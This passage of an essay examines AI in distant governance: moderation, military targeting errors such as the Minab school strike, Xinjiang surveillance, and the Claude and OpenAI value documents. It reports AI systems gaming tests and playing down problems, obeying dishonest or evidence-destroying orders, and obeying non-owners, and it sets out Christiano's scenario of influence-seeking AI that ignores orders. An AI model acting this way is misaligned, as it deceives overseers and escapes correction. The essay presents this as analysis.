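Mona Elswah and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US research and advocacy group, examined moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua in reports published in 2024 and 2025. They found large differences between companies. For Kiswahili, Meta applied mostly global rules, TikTok adapted its approach more to the region, and the Tanzanian platform JamiiForums used local staff who knew the context. The reports also describe a shortage of good training data for automated systems, and reviewers who have to judge dialects they do not speak well.

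Language models now read Amharic and Burmese far better than Facebook's filters did in 2018, so companies can check many more posts in such languages. Outsiders still have few ways to find out how well companies do this. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many human moderators they have for each official EU language. Meta must therefore publish a figure for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not for Amharic, which has tens of millions.

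## Surveillance and military targeting where errors go uninvestigated

Armies and police forces hear little about some of their worst mistakes. People killed in a mistaken airstrike cannot complain, and the survivors may be afraid to, because those who ordered the strike took them for the enemy. By contrast, a family whose ration card is cancelled by mistake can at least go to an office and ask for it back.

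Security forces are more likely to learn about threats they missed than about harmless people they targeted, which pushes them to target more people. A police force that overlooks a bomber finds out when the bomb goes off, but no such event reveals that a person it detained was harmless. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes and 20 of them kill civilians. If it counts everyone it kills as a fighter unless its own video shows otherwise, and the video does so for only one strike, its records will show a 1% error rate. A model trained on those records would count the other 19 strikes that killed civilians as successes and select similar targets.

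Outsiders can't easily correct such records, because the operator also decides who counts as a threat. Bank records in Telangana showed whether a farmer had really cashed a cheque, but there is no comparable record of whether a man opening a gate in Mosul was a militant.

### Airstrikes in Iraq

In 2014 a US-led coalition began bombing the Islamic State group (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. A coalition spokesman called the campaign one of the most precise in military history. The coalition published monthly reports on civilian deaths but did not routinely send investigators to the places it had bombed, citing security and lack of access.

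In *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) describe visiting three areas of Nineveh province after ISIS had lost them: the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood of eastern Mosul. They went to all 103 sites that aircraft had hit there under ISIS rule, because starting from reports of deaths would have led them to the worst strikes. They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. They also mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived and checked each allegation with local officials.

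The Iraqi air force had bombed the same places, so US Air Force analysts compared the 103 locations with the coalition's log to identify the coalition's strikes. They counted a strike as probably the coalition's if the log listed one within 50 metres. The journalists also tried a limit of 600 metres because they had found errors in the log.

| | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
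| Within 50 metres of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| Within 600 metres of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Coalition's own figures for Iraq | Over 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% |

On the stricter count, one strike in five killed a civilian, 31 times the official rate of one in 157. Because the sample was only 30 strikes, the true rate in places like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, though even 8% would be twelve times the official rate.

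The factor of 31 may not hold for the whole war. All three sampled areas were built-up, and strikes on fighters in open desert presumably killed fewer civilians. But the sample left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths, and all strikes after December 2016, when the coalition let more ground commanders call them in.

### How the official count missed deaths

The coalition's own staff reported most of the deaths in the official count, after noticing civilians in aerial footage, which cannot show people under a roof. When outsiders reported deaths, the coalition looked for a matching strike in its log and usually dismissed the report if it found none. An Air Force captain told the journalists that investigators had the coordinates of every strike. But the analysts judged it unlikely that the coalition had hit Qaiyara's main bridge, a strike the coalition had shown in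 a video it published.

In central Qaiyara, 13 of 40 airstrikes killed 43 civilians over two years. The coalition had acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force none. Across the three areas, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby for about half of the strikes that killed civilians. Many of these strikes seemed to result from poor or outdated intelligence.

In September 2015 the coalition bombed Basim Razzo's house in Mosul and his brother's next door, killing his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. It had received intelligence that the houses were an ISIS command centre, possibly because ISIS had once occupied a former military post nearby. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days, and the footage showed no suspicious activity. Analysts noted that ISIS tended to hide its weapons, so the absence of visible weapons did not count in the family's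 favour. They also saw no women or children outside, but women in the city rarely went out under ISIS, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat.

Less than six weeks after the strike, an internal assessment concluded that the coalition had probably killed civilians and recommended a full investigation. The coalition left the deaths out of its public count, which it later blamed on an "administrative oversight", and Razzo could not get an answer for more than a year. Most families in Mosul would have had less chance of being heard than Razzo, who had studied in Michigan and had a relative at Yale who wrote about the strike in the New York Times. In 2017 US officers offered him $15,000, which he refused. He also wanted a document showing that he did not belong to ISIS. The military's investigation found that its targeting process "remains sound".

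### A reform and its reversal

Khan later obtained 1,311 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. Her New York Times article on them, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, says the military judged 216 of the reports credible. It interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases, and none of the documents contained a finding of wrongdoing. In many cases, the command that approved a strike also examined it. One researcher tried in 2018 to find patterns across the assessments, but said the official study omitted almost all his findings.

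In August 2022, after this and other reporting, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. CIVIC (2022), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, noted that the plan required the military to address misidentification and cognitive bias in targeting and to improve its investigations. The Pentagon also promised a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence with about 30 staff, according to CBS News' *Pentagon releases plan to mitigate civilian casualties in U.S. airstrikes*.

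The Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that by February 2025 the military had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, despite slow hiring and poor guidance. A database of civilian harm was due to begin operating that October. Then senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had not announced a decision on them by April 2026, but the military had already stopped funding the database and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

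The US was at war with Iran when the watchdog reported this in May 2026. On the same day, the commander in charge of the war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The database could have helped corroborate them. The centre had meanwhile been developing an AI assistant to speed up its work, according to an unreleased Pentagon report described in The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

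The centre still exists because Congress wrote it into law, Just Security notes, but that has not kept it staffed. ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed* reports that the Pentagon is considering restoring part of the programme.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

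At least one US missile hit the school, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). A US official told the AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the site. The US opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, an unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026). By early July, the government had not directly accepted blame in public. Hegseth said in March that the US never targets civilians.

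Most accounts of the cause agree that the intelligence was out of date. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the targeting staff missed the note and the military's systems did not share information. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab reported that the warnings were built into the software used to develop targets. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions.

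The role of AI in the school strike is disputed. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign as a whole. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists reliance on Maven, old intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff as contributing factors, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). But sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to human error.

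Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by the US company Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts could all be partly true. Software may have recommended a target from a record that someone had failed to update, and an officer may then have approved the target. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, an officer who approves recommendations without time to investigate them has formal authority but little real authority. Amodei's uncertainty suggests that a company can supply part of a targeting system without being able to learn what happened when the military used it.

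The pace of the strikes made checking harder. US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). If checking one target takes an hour, checking 1,000 in a day takes about 42 people working around the clock. Planners presumably checked many of the first targets before the war. But if 1% of the records for all 13,000 targets were out of date, 130 strikes would have relied on old information in the first month, while the investigation of a strike on the first day was expected to take several months.

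Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. The US military has nevertheless tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that searches every database might have found the analyst's note, but it would do less about the problem CNN's sources described, which was that officials ignored existing warnings.

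### Policing by app in Xinjiang

The US military says it wants to avoid killing civilians, so each wrongful death is a failure by its own standards. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the authorities treated ordinary behaviour as suspicious, and much of what an outsider would call error was therefore what the central government had asked for.

Xinjiang is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. The Chinese government blamed Uyghur separatists for several deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014, and then began a security campaign. From 2017, by most outside estimates, it held a million or more people in camps without trial. Police chose whom to investigate partly by using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits to people's homes.

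Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials used to communicate with this platform. It worked with a German security company to examine the code, and published the results in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The app prompted officials to record details that included a person's height, blood type, religious practices and the colour of their car. Grounds for suspicion included:

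- using an unusual amount of electricity;
- avoiding the front door or seldom socialising with neighbours;
- having WhatsApp or any of about 50 other network tools on a phone;
- driving a car registered to someone else;
- staying abroad too long.

When the platform flagged someone, it sent an instruction to a nearby official, who questioned the person, often searched their phone, and reported back through the app. The app showed simple rules, such as one to investigate anyone whose name did not match a car's registration. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may have used more complex methods.

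According to a leaked government bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to what the bulletin called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

In 2020 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that officials had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman was on the list for links to "sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch called it.

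The Chinese government rejects this account. It describes the camps as vocational training centres that countered extremism, and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. It says its use of technology is lawful and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since the end of 2016. Its embassy in London called the leaked documents fabrications. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, a conclusion China also rejected.

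An absence of attacks cannot show that the platform chose the right people. In a hypothetical city of one million, 100 people are planning violence. A system that identifies 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 10,089 people, of whom 9,999 are harmless. If the police detain them all, attacks may well fall, and the police can credit the system's precision even though it was wrong about 99% of the people it flagged.

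Officials followed the central authorities closely because they risked punishment if they neglected the platform's instructions and had little to fear from detaining a harmless person. Detainees had no independent court to appeal to, and the authorities obstructed foreign reporters. Outsiders learned about the camps mainly from leaks, people who had left, and satellite images.

Democracies also use secret policing systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares the Xinjiang platform with five AI systems used in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. It found features that enable repression in democracies and autocracies alike, although the researchers had expected these to vary strongly with the type of government. One such feature was that users did not follow procedures for human oversight. Centralised systems run by security and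 military bodies often escaped formal oversight altogether. The comparison covers only six systems, chosen partly because public information about them existed, so it cannot show how common these features are.

### Does AI tell a repressive ruler more or less?

A ruler who punishes critics has trouble finding out what people think, because the more people fear him, the more of them pretend to support him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

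The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI inherits this problem through its training data. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 residents are angry with the governor. Before a wave of arrests, 300 of them say so online, and afterwards only 10 do. A model that measures discontent by counting angry posters would estimate it at 3% before the arrests and 0.1% after, although it stayed at 10%. The model also has fewer complaints to learn from, and people who still complain may use hints and puns that it does not recognise.

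Eddie Yang used an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship to test how repression affects automated censorship. A model identified posts to censor less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when more people wrote what they really thought. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but data from freer societies helped, so a censor may depend on free speech in other countries to recognise criticism at home.

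Censorship can also change what a model learns. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language models trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with others trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The models trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms, which affected how they rated the tone of news headlines. An official who used such a model to judge public opinion could mistake government propaganda for what people believed.

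The opposing argument is that surveillance lets a ruler learn about people without asking them. People can hide their opinions more easily than their movements, purchases and contacts. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu argues that surveillance helps a ruler find and arrest committed opponents instead of buying the whole population's support with public services. When Chinese counties introduced digital surveillance systems, arrests of political activists rose and the provision of public goods fell.

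*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja and colleagues, provides further support. Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and places that had bought more of it went on to have less unrest than expected. The researchers used weather to separate the technology's effect from other differences between places. People protest more on fine days, but good weather increased protests less where the police had more of the technology.

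The two sides measure different kinds of knowledge. Facial recognition can identify who attended a protest about polluted water, but it can't detect the pollution, and if the police stop the protest early, the ruler may never find out about it. Xu Xu's finding on public goods suggests that knowing more about opponents does not make a government more responsive to everyone else. A ruler could still learn about the pollution from sensors or an honest survey. Eddie Yang's results suggest he could also get around censored data by giving his own officials models trained on foreign text while keeping those models from the public. But those officials would still need to feel safe telling him what they found.

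## What changes when the agent is an AI system

An AI system has no career or family that a ruler can threaten, so it can report bad news without needing protection from him. Several other weaknesses of human officials have no direct counterpart in software. But many of the same problems still arise among the people around the system.

| Trouble with human officials | What an AI system changes | What remains |
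|---|---|---|
| They take bribes | Money does not tempt it | The people who supply its data or write its instructions can still take bribes |
| They favour relatives and friends | It has none on the spot | The headman does, and he may keep the scanner |
| They hide bad news to protect their careers | It has no career | Its operators have careers, and they choose which of its reports to pass on |
| They move on after a few years | It can stay in one post indefinitely | The officials who set its targets still move on |
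| Nobody sees what they do | It can log every step | Someone has to read the log |

Logs are probably the largest gain, because no empire had a full record of what its governors did. Suppose a system makes a million ration decisions a month, and auditors check 2,000 of them at random. If 5% of the decisions are wrong, the auditors will find about 100 errors and can estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point. But if the system wrongly cuts off only ten families, the auditors have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. A log also contains only what reached the system, so it may show that a fingerprint scan failed but not that a child in the house then went hungry.

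### New ways to drift

A tax collector who takes a bribe knows what the ministry wants and does something else. An AI system may produce a result nobody wanted by following its instructions, or by doing whatever its training rewarded. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well on tasks, such as writing the expected answers to a software test into the program or playing down problems. Officials game targets too. In Jharkhand, they raised the share of linked cards by deleting unlinked ones. But an official who meets a target by harming people may know that he is harming them, and may stop or tell someone.

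Distribution shift is a particular problem in places that produce little data. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 1,042 questions to 15 models without internet access. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. In the written answers whose citations the researchers checked, only about half of the cited legal provisions were correct. Models whose answers kept closest to the question tended to be less accurate, so a distant reader could not have judged the answers' accuracy by how relevant they sounded.

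Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could look up the law. Colombia makes that possible by publishing its laws, in a language that hundreds of millions of people speak, but no model can look up a village's unwritten rules about grazing or inheritance.

The most important difference may be that AI agents are more obedient. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people and AI models received the same instructions from human principals. In one experiment, the agent reported a series of die rolls, and higher numbers earned more money. In another, the agent declared income for a tax that went to charity. Human agents carried out about 25–40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60–95%.

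In the study, adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's instructions reduced cheating the most, though all four models tested are now old. Such a ban can be relied on only if someone other than the principal is able to add it.

Participants were also less honest when they could give a machine vaguer orders. About 95% were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they had to write an exact rule for a machine. When they only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. A ministry could likewise tell a system to cut spending without ever writing an order to refuse food to eligible families. These experiments had small stakes, so they show little about what an official would do under threat of prison.

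An obedient agent may also obey the wrong person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that AI agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that a manager's permission could lead an agent to break a rule. Supervisors in Udaipur similarly undermined the nurses' time clocks by authorising exceptions.

### One model in a thousand places

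Suppose a thousand district offices each have a 5% chance of misreading a new rule and refusing aid to everyone it covers. If the offices err independently, about 50 of them will fail, give or take 7. Now suppose all thousand use the same model, which has a 5% chance of misreading the rule. The average is still 50 failures, but there is a 95% chance that no office fails and a 5% chance that they all do.

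Most real arrangements fall between these extremes. For n offices that each fail with probability p, and a correlation of ρ between the failures of any two, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Average failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 218 |

Human officials are not fully independent either. In 1958 officials across China exaggerated their harvests because they faced the same pressure. Even a correlation of 0.01 between officials' errors more than triples the spread.

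The spread matters because places that fail together are harder to help. A ministry that can fix 100 offices a month can handle 50 simultaneous failures within a month, but a thousand would take ten months. Inspectors also can't find mistakes by comparing neighbours, as China's air-monitoring network did, if all the neighbours are wrong in the same way. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research on how systems built from shared components can exclude the same people everywhere. A family refused by one office would then gain nothing by applying to the next.

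The internet has already had failures of this kind. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), mostly a fictional story about 2028, starts from the real outages of October and November 2025, when a minor bug at one major provider disrupted many of the world's biggest services.

Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. When models in the Colombian test got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model, partly because the vote included some weak models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share their errors, so replacing the weak models with better ones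 would not necessarily make the errors independent.

A single good model can still be the better choice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) concludes that using one algorithm everywhere is less of a problem than critics suppose, though it accepts that using a variety has an informational advantage if the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. If the shared model had a 1% chance of misreading the rule instead of 5%, the average number of failures would fall from 50 to 10. Engineers could also correct a mistake in all thousand offices at once, whereas a ministry would have to retrain 50 separate groups of clerks. However, the engineers can do so only after someone tells them about the mistake.

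### Do smarter agents leave their principals worse off?

AI systems are also becoming more capable, and researchers disagree about how this affects the people who rely on them. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose control, one gradual and one sudden. In the gradual one, machine learning makes institutions much better at reaching goals they can measure, while the goals people care about remain hard to measure. For example, automated law enforcement might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding its own failures.

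In the sudden scenario in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, training produces some systems that seek influence. Such a system would have reason to behave well at first, because good results would bring it more responsibility. It might stop behaving well during a war or disaster, when many automated systems were failing together and people could no longer do without them. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. In one version of the scenario, military leaders give an order and discover that the automated institutions under them ignore it. The leaders would have what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but no real authority.

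The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit what economists know about agents. He argued that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find only modest losses. These losses include agency rents, the extra gains an agent makes because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson expected rents to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. In his example, a twelve-year-old monarch looking for advisers would not obviously be worse off with cleverer ones.

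Hanson also listed conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, unclear outcomes and agents who can easily coordinate. The first two fit a periphery well. Copies of one model might also coordinate easily, but a principal who can replace one AI system with another has some protection, because competition keeps rents down.

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong answered with examples of real monarchs. Richard III of England was protector to the twelve-year-old Edward V before taking the throne from him in 1483. The chief administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed a ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study places where strong institutions punish serious betrayal, and that Hanson's reassurance depends on such institutions. A reader replied that these examples prove little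 on their own, because showing that a gap in ability makes matters worse would require knowing whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult ones.

The economic models cannot settle the dispute because they measure how much an agent gains from a task, but not what the agent does with the gains. An emperor could use the Becker-Stigler condition to calculate what it costs to keep a governor honest, but not to predict whether the governor will spend his savings on an army. Christiano has explained that ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario if AI systems accumulated them and later used them to compete with people.

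Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they exclude cases where a system finds a harmful method that nobody had thought of. Few of them include a principal who is less capable than the agent. Small changes in their assumptions can change the results.

The models also usually assume that someone can enforce a contract, which is the assumption that fits a periphery worst. People's ability to stop using AI agents they cannot hold to their terms is not a reliable substitute for enforcement. A ministry could stop using them, but it has no reason to if it hears only good reports, and a family that depends on a ration cannot choose another system. Hanson is right that greater intelligence does not by itself make an agent less loyal. But his evidence comes mainly from settings where misconduct has consequences, so it is least reassuring about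 places without courts.

### Governments that no longer need people

A loyal AI agent could also weaken people's influence by making their cooperation unnecessary. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system tries to seize power. Governments have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers, for instance, gave rulers a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights.

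If AI systems did most of this work, a government could raise money and keep order with much less cooperation from the public. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. They think the public's loss of influence could become permanent, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

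The history of distant rule only partly supports this argument. King Leopold's agents in the Congo needed workers badly, and they took hostages to force people to work. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. Kakuma is closer to the rentier state. Donors pay for the food, so WFP can reduce rations there without losing tax revenue. In this respect, refugees there already live under the kind of authority that Kulveit and colleagues fear for whole countries.

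### Clerks and soldiers who refuse

Even a ruler who needed nothing else from a distant population usually needed some of its members to carry out his orders. In April 1930, soldiers of the Royal Garhwal Rifles, an Indian regiment of the British colonial army, refused to act against unarmed protesters in Peshawar. Others undermined harmful systems by revealing information. Morel did so as a shipping clerk, a whistleblower explained the ration fraud in Uttar Pradesh, and leaked documents showed how police in Xinjiang chose whom to detain.

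People who refuse orders are an unreliable check. Other troops shot and killed many protesters in Peshawar, and courts martial imprisoned the leaders of the soldiers who had refused. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Most of Leopold's soldiers obeyed. Refusal can also serve bad ends, as when officials ignore a lawful reform because it threatens their income.

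A ruler who needs many people to carry out a secret abuse has to worry that any of them might expose it. If each person has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, exposure is almost certain with a thousand people but only about 10% likely with ten people and an automated system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar point about coups, which have needed many conspirators but might need only a small group with highly advanced AI. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that a system that logs everything gives each of the ten more to leak.

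Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if people succeed in controlling them, will not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A government might reasonably want the first two, but it gets the third as well, and so loses officials who would refuse an order on principle, such as a soldier who will not shoot.

Competition could push militaries to replace human operators with AI systems sooner. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will conclude they should make this change because AI systems are faster and possibly cheaper, and that holding back may look irresponsible.

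Developers can train AI systems to refuse too. But when *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested whether 16 models would follow instructions to destroy evidence of a crime for a fictional company, some always refused and others always obeyed. A ruler whose model refuses may therefore need to find only one other model, instead of the thousands of people needed to replace an army that refuses.

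*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) takes the opposite view, that authoritarian governments will find autonomous AI systems too unpredictable to rely on. If so, this unpredictability might sometimes protect people from a bad ruler. But the systems would be just as unpredictable for a good ruler, and nothing suggests they would disobey mainly when an order was wrong.

### Would anyone notice in time?

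*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, gives several replies to Kulveit and colleagues. It argues that people will still own most of the wealth, and that leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. It concludes that a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power than everyone is to lose it. The author guesses that scenarios in which developers solve the technical problem of alignment but all humans still lose power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

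This may be a good objection to the idea that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it should do little to reassure people on the periphery, who already live under decisions that a few others make elsewhere. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it.

The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI could be a very good outcome if the AI is well aligned, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Experience in peripheries gives this some support. In Uganda, district officials diverted school grants, and parents might have preferred a machine that paid the full amount. The gain would depend on who could later change the machine's instructions.

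A gradual problem leaves time to respond only if news of the early harm reaches someone who can act on it. The most hopeful reply, that people will understand the problem better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them, depends on that news. In China's famine, it seems to have taken about two years to reach such people. An AI adviser in the capital would not have shortened that delay if it had read only the official harvest reports.

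If a government or company uses the same model in places with and without courts and newspapers, people with access to them may expose a flaw, and a single correction could also protect people who have no way to complain. People in Pretoria might discover that a model misreads bank records before it harms anyone in a refugee camp. But some flaws may appear only where nobody is checking, as when a model classifies a herder as poor because it doesn't count goats as wealth, or mistakes a local joke for a threat.

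## Whether trained-in values hold without supervision

Where no court, newspaper or inspector will correct an AI system, its behaviour depends on what its developer trained into it. A colonial governor's oath did not change his character, but developers can shape the AI system itself. They can also test it before deploying it and give every copy the same training.

Much of this work starts from a written description of how a model should behave, which developers use in training. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wrote the document primarily for Claude to read, and treats it as the final authority over any other training or instruction. The company also warns that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its equivalent the Model Spec.

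### What the two documents ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI both rank the people who may give a model orders. Anthropic generally trusts itself most, then operators, the businesses that build services on Claude, and then users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar ranking of OpenAI, developers and users, called the chain of command, for cases where their instructions conflict. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to obey users and developers unless a request falls into a specific category that calls for refusal or a safer answer.

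| | Claude's Constitution (January 2026) | Model Spec (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate authority | Rests on current laws and norms, which make Anthropic responsible for Claude, and lapses if someone steals the model | Rests on the chain of command |
| Illegitimate power | Claude should refuse to help anyone gain it, including Anthropic | OpenAI rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life |
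| Refusing orders | Claude may decline openly, but may not deceive, sabotage or resist being shut down | The model refuses within set categories |
| Reporting problems | Claude should raise concerns with the people it works for, and for now should not go to outsiders on its own | The model should be open with users about what it has done, and should not act as an enforcer of law or morality |

Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes Anthropic's instruction that Claude "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic makes the request. Anthropic reasons that people who seize power have always needed many soldiers, officials and employees to help them. If AI systems take over those jobs, it wants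 Claude's refusal to help stop such seizures, as human refusal sometimes did.

Anthropic suggests judging whether power is legitimate by asking whether someone is gaining it by fair means, whether it remains subject to checks such as elections, courts and a free press, and whether they are acting openly. In a periphery, no court or election could stop an aid agency, a warlord or an occupying army, so Claude would have to tell them apart by their methods and openness. It may know little about either beyond what the operator has told it.

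The people a system affects most may have no place in either ranking. If a ministry uses Claude to decide on rations, the ministry is the operator and its staff are the users. Anthropic asks Claude to consider the interests of other people affected, but a hungry family cannot give it instructions. People who talk to Claude directly have some protections that no operator can remove. For example, Claude should tell them what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. A household that a model scores from its phone records never talks to the model, so it does not get this protection.

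Neither document allows a model to do what Edmund Morel did when he told the public what he had learned about the Congo. Anthropic accepts in principle that Claude might one day report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. It rules this out for now because it does not trust Claude's judgement enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for receiving such reports. Each of these reasons is stronger in a periphery, where a model knows less about the place and has fewer trustworthy people to tell. But a model can then report a problem only to the people it works for, which helps if they don't know about the harm but not if they ordered it.

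Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. An army or a ministry may therefore be using a model whose values differ from those Anthropic has published.

### Following the law instead

A company that writes values for a model used worldwide is making choices that nobody elected it to make. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes relying more on laws. It argues that governments should ensure AI agents are designed to obey a broad set of legal requirements, including core criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse orders to break them. The paper's main concern is "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to the people they work for and indifferent to the law. According to the paper, the danger is greatest in government, where such agents could replace officials who might have refused an illegal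 order.

This would not require the law to treat AI systems as people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) makes the related point that AI agents will in practice either comply with the law or break it, whatever their legal status. For example, a founder might send agents to research a market, design a prototype and write a pitch to investors, and one of them might breach a website's terms or mislead the investors.

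The proposal has an advantage for governing from a distance, because a ministry can quietly change a model's instructions but not the criminal code, which outsiders can read. However, an agent that follows the law needs law to follow, and a periphery may have little law, too many versions of it, or bad law.

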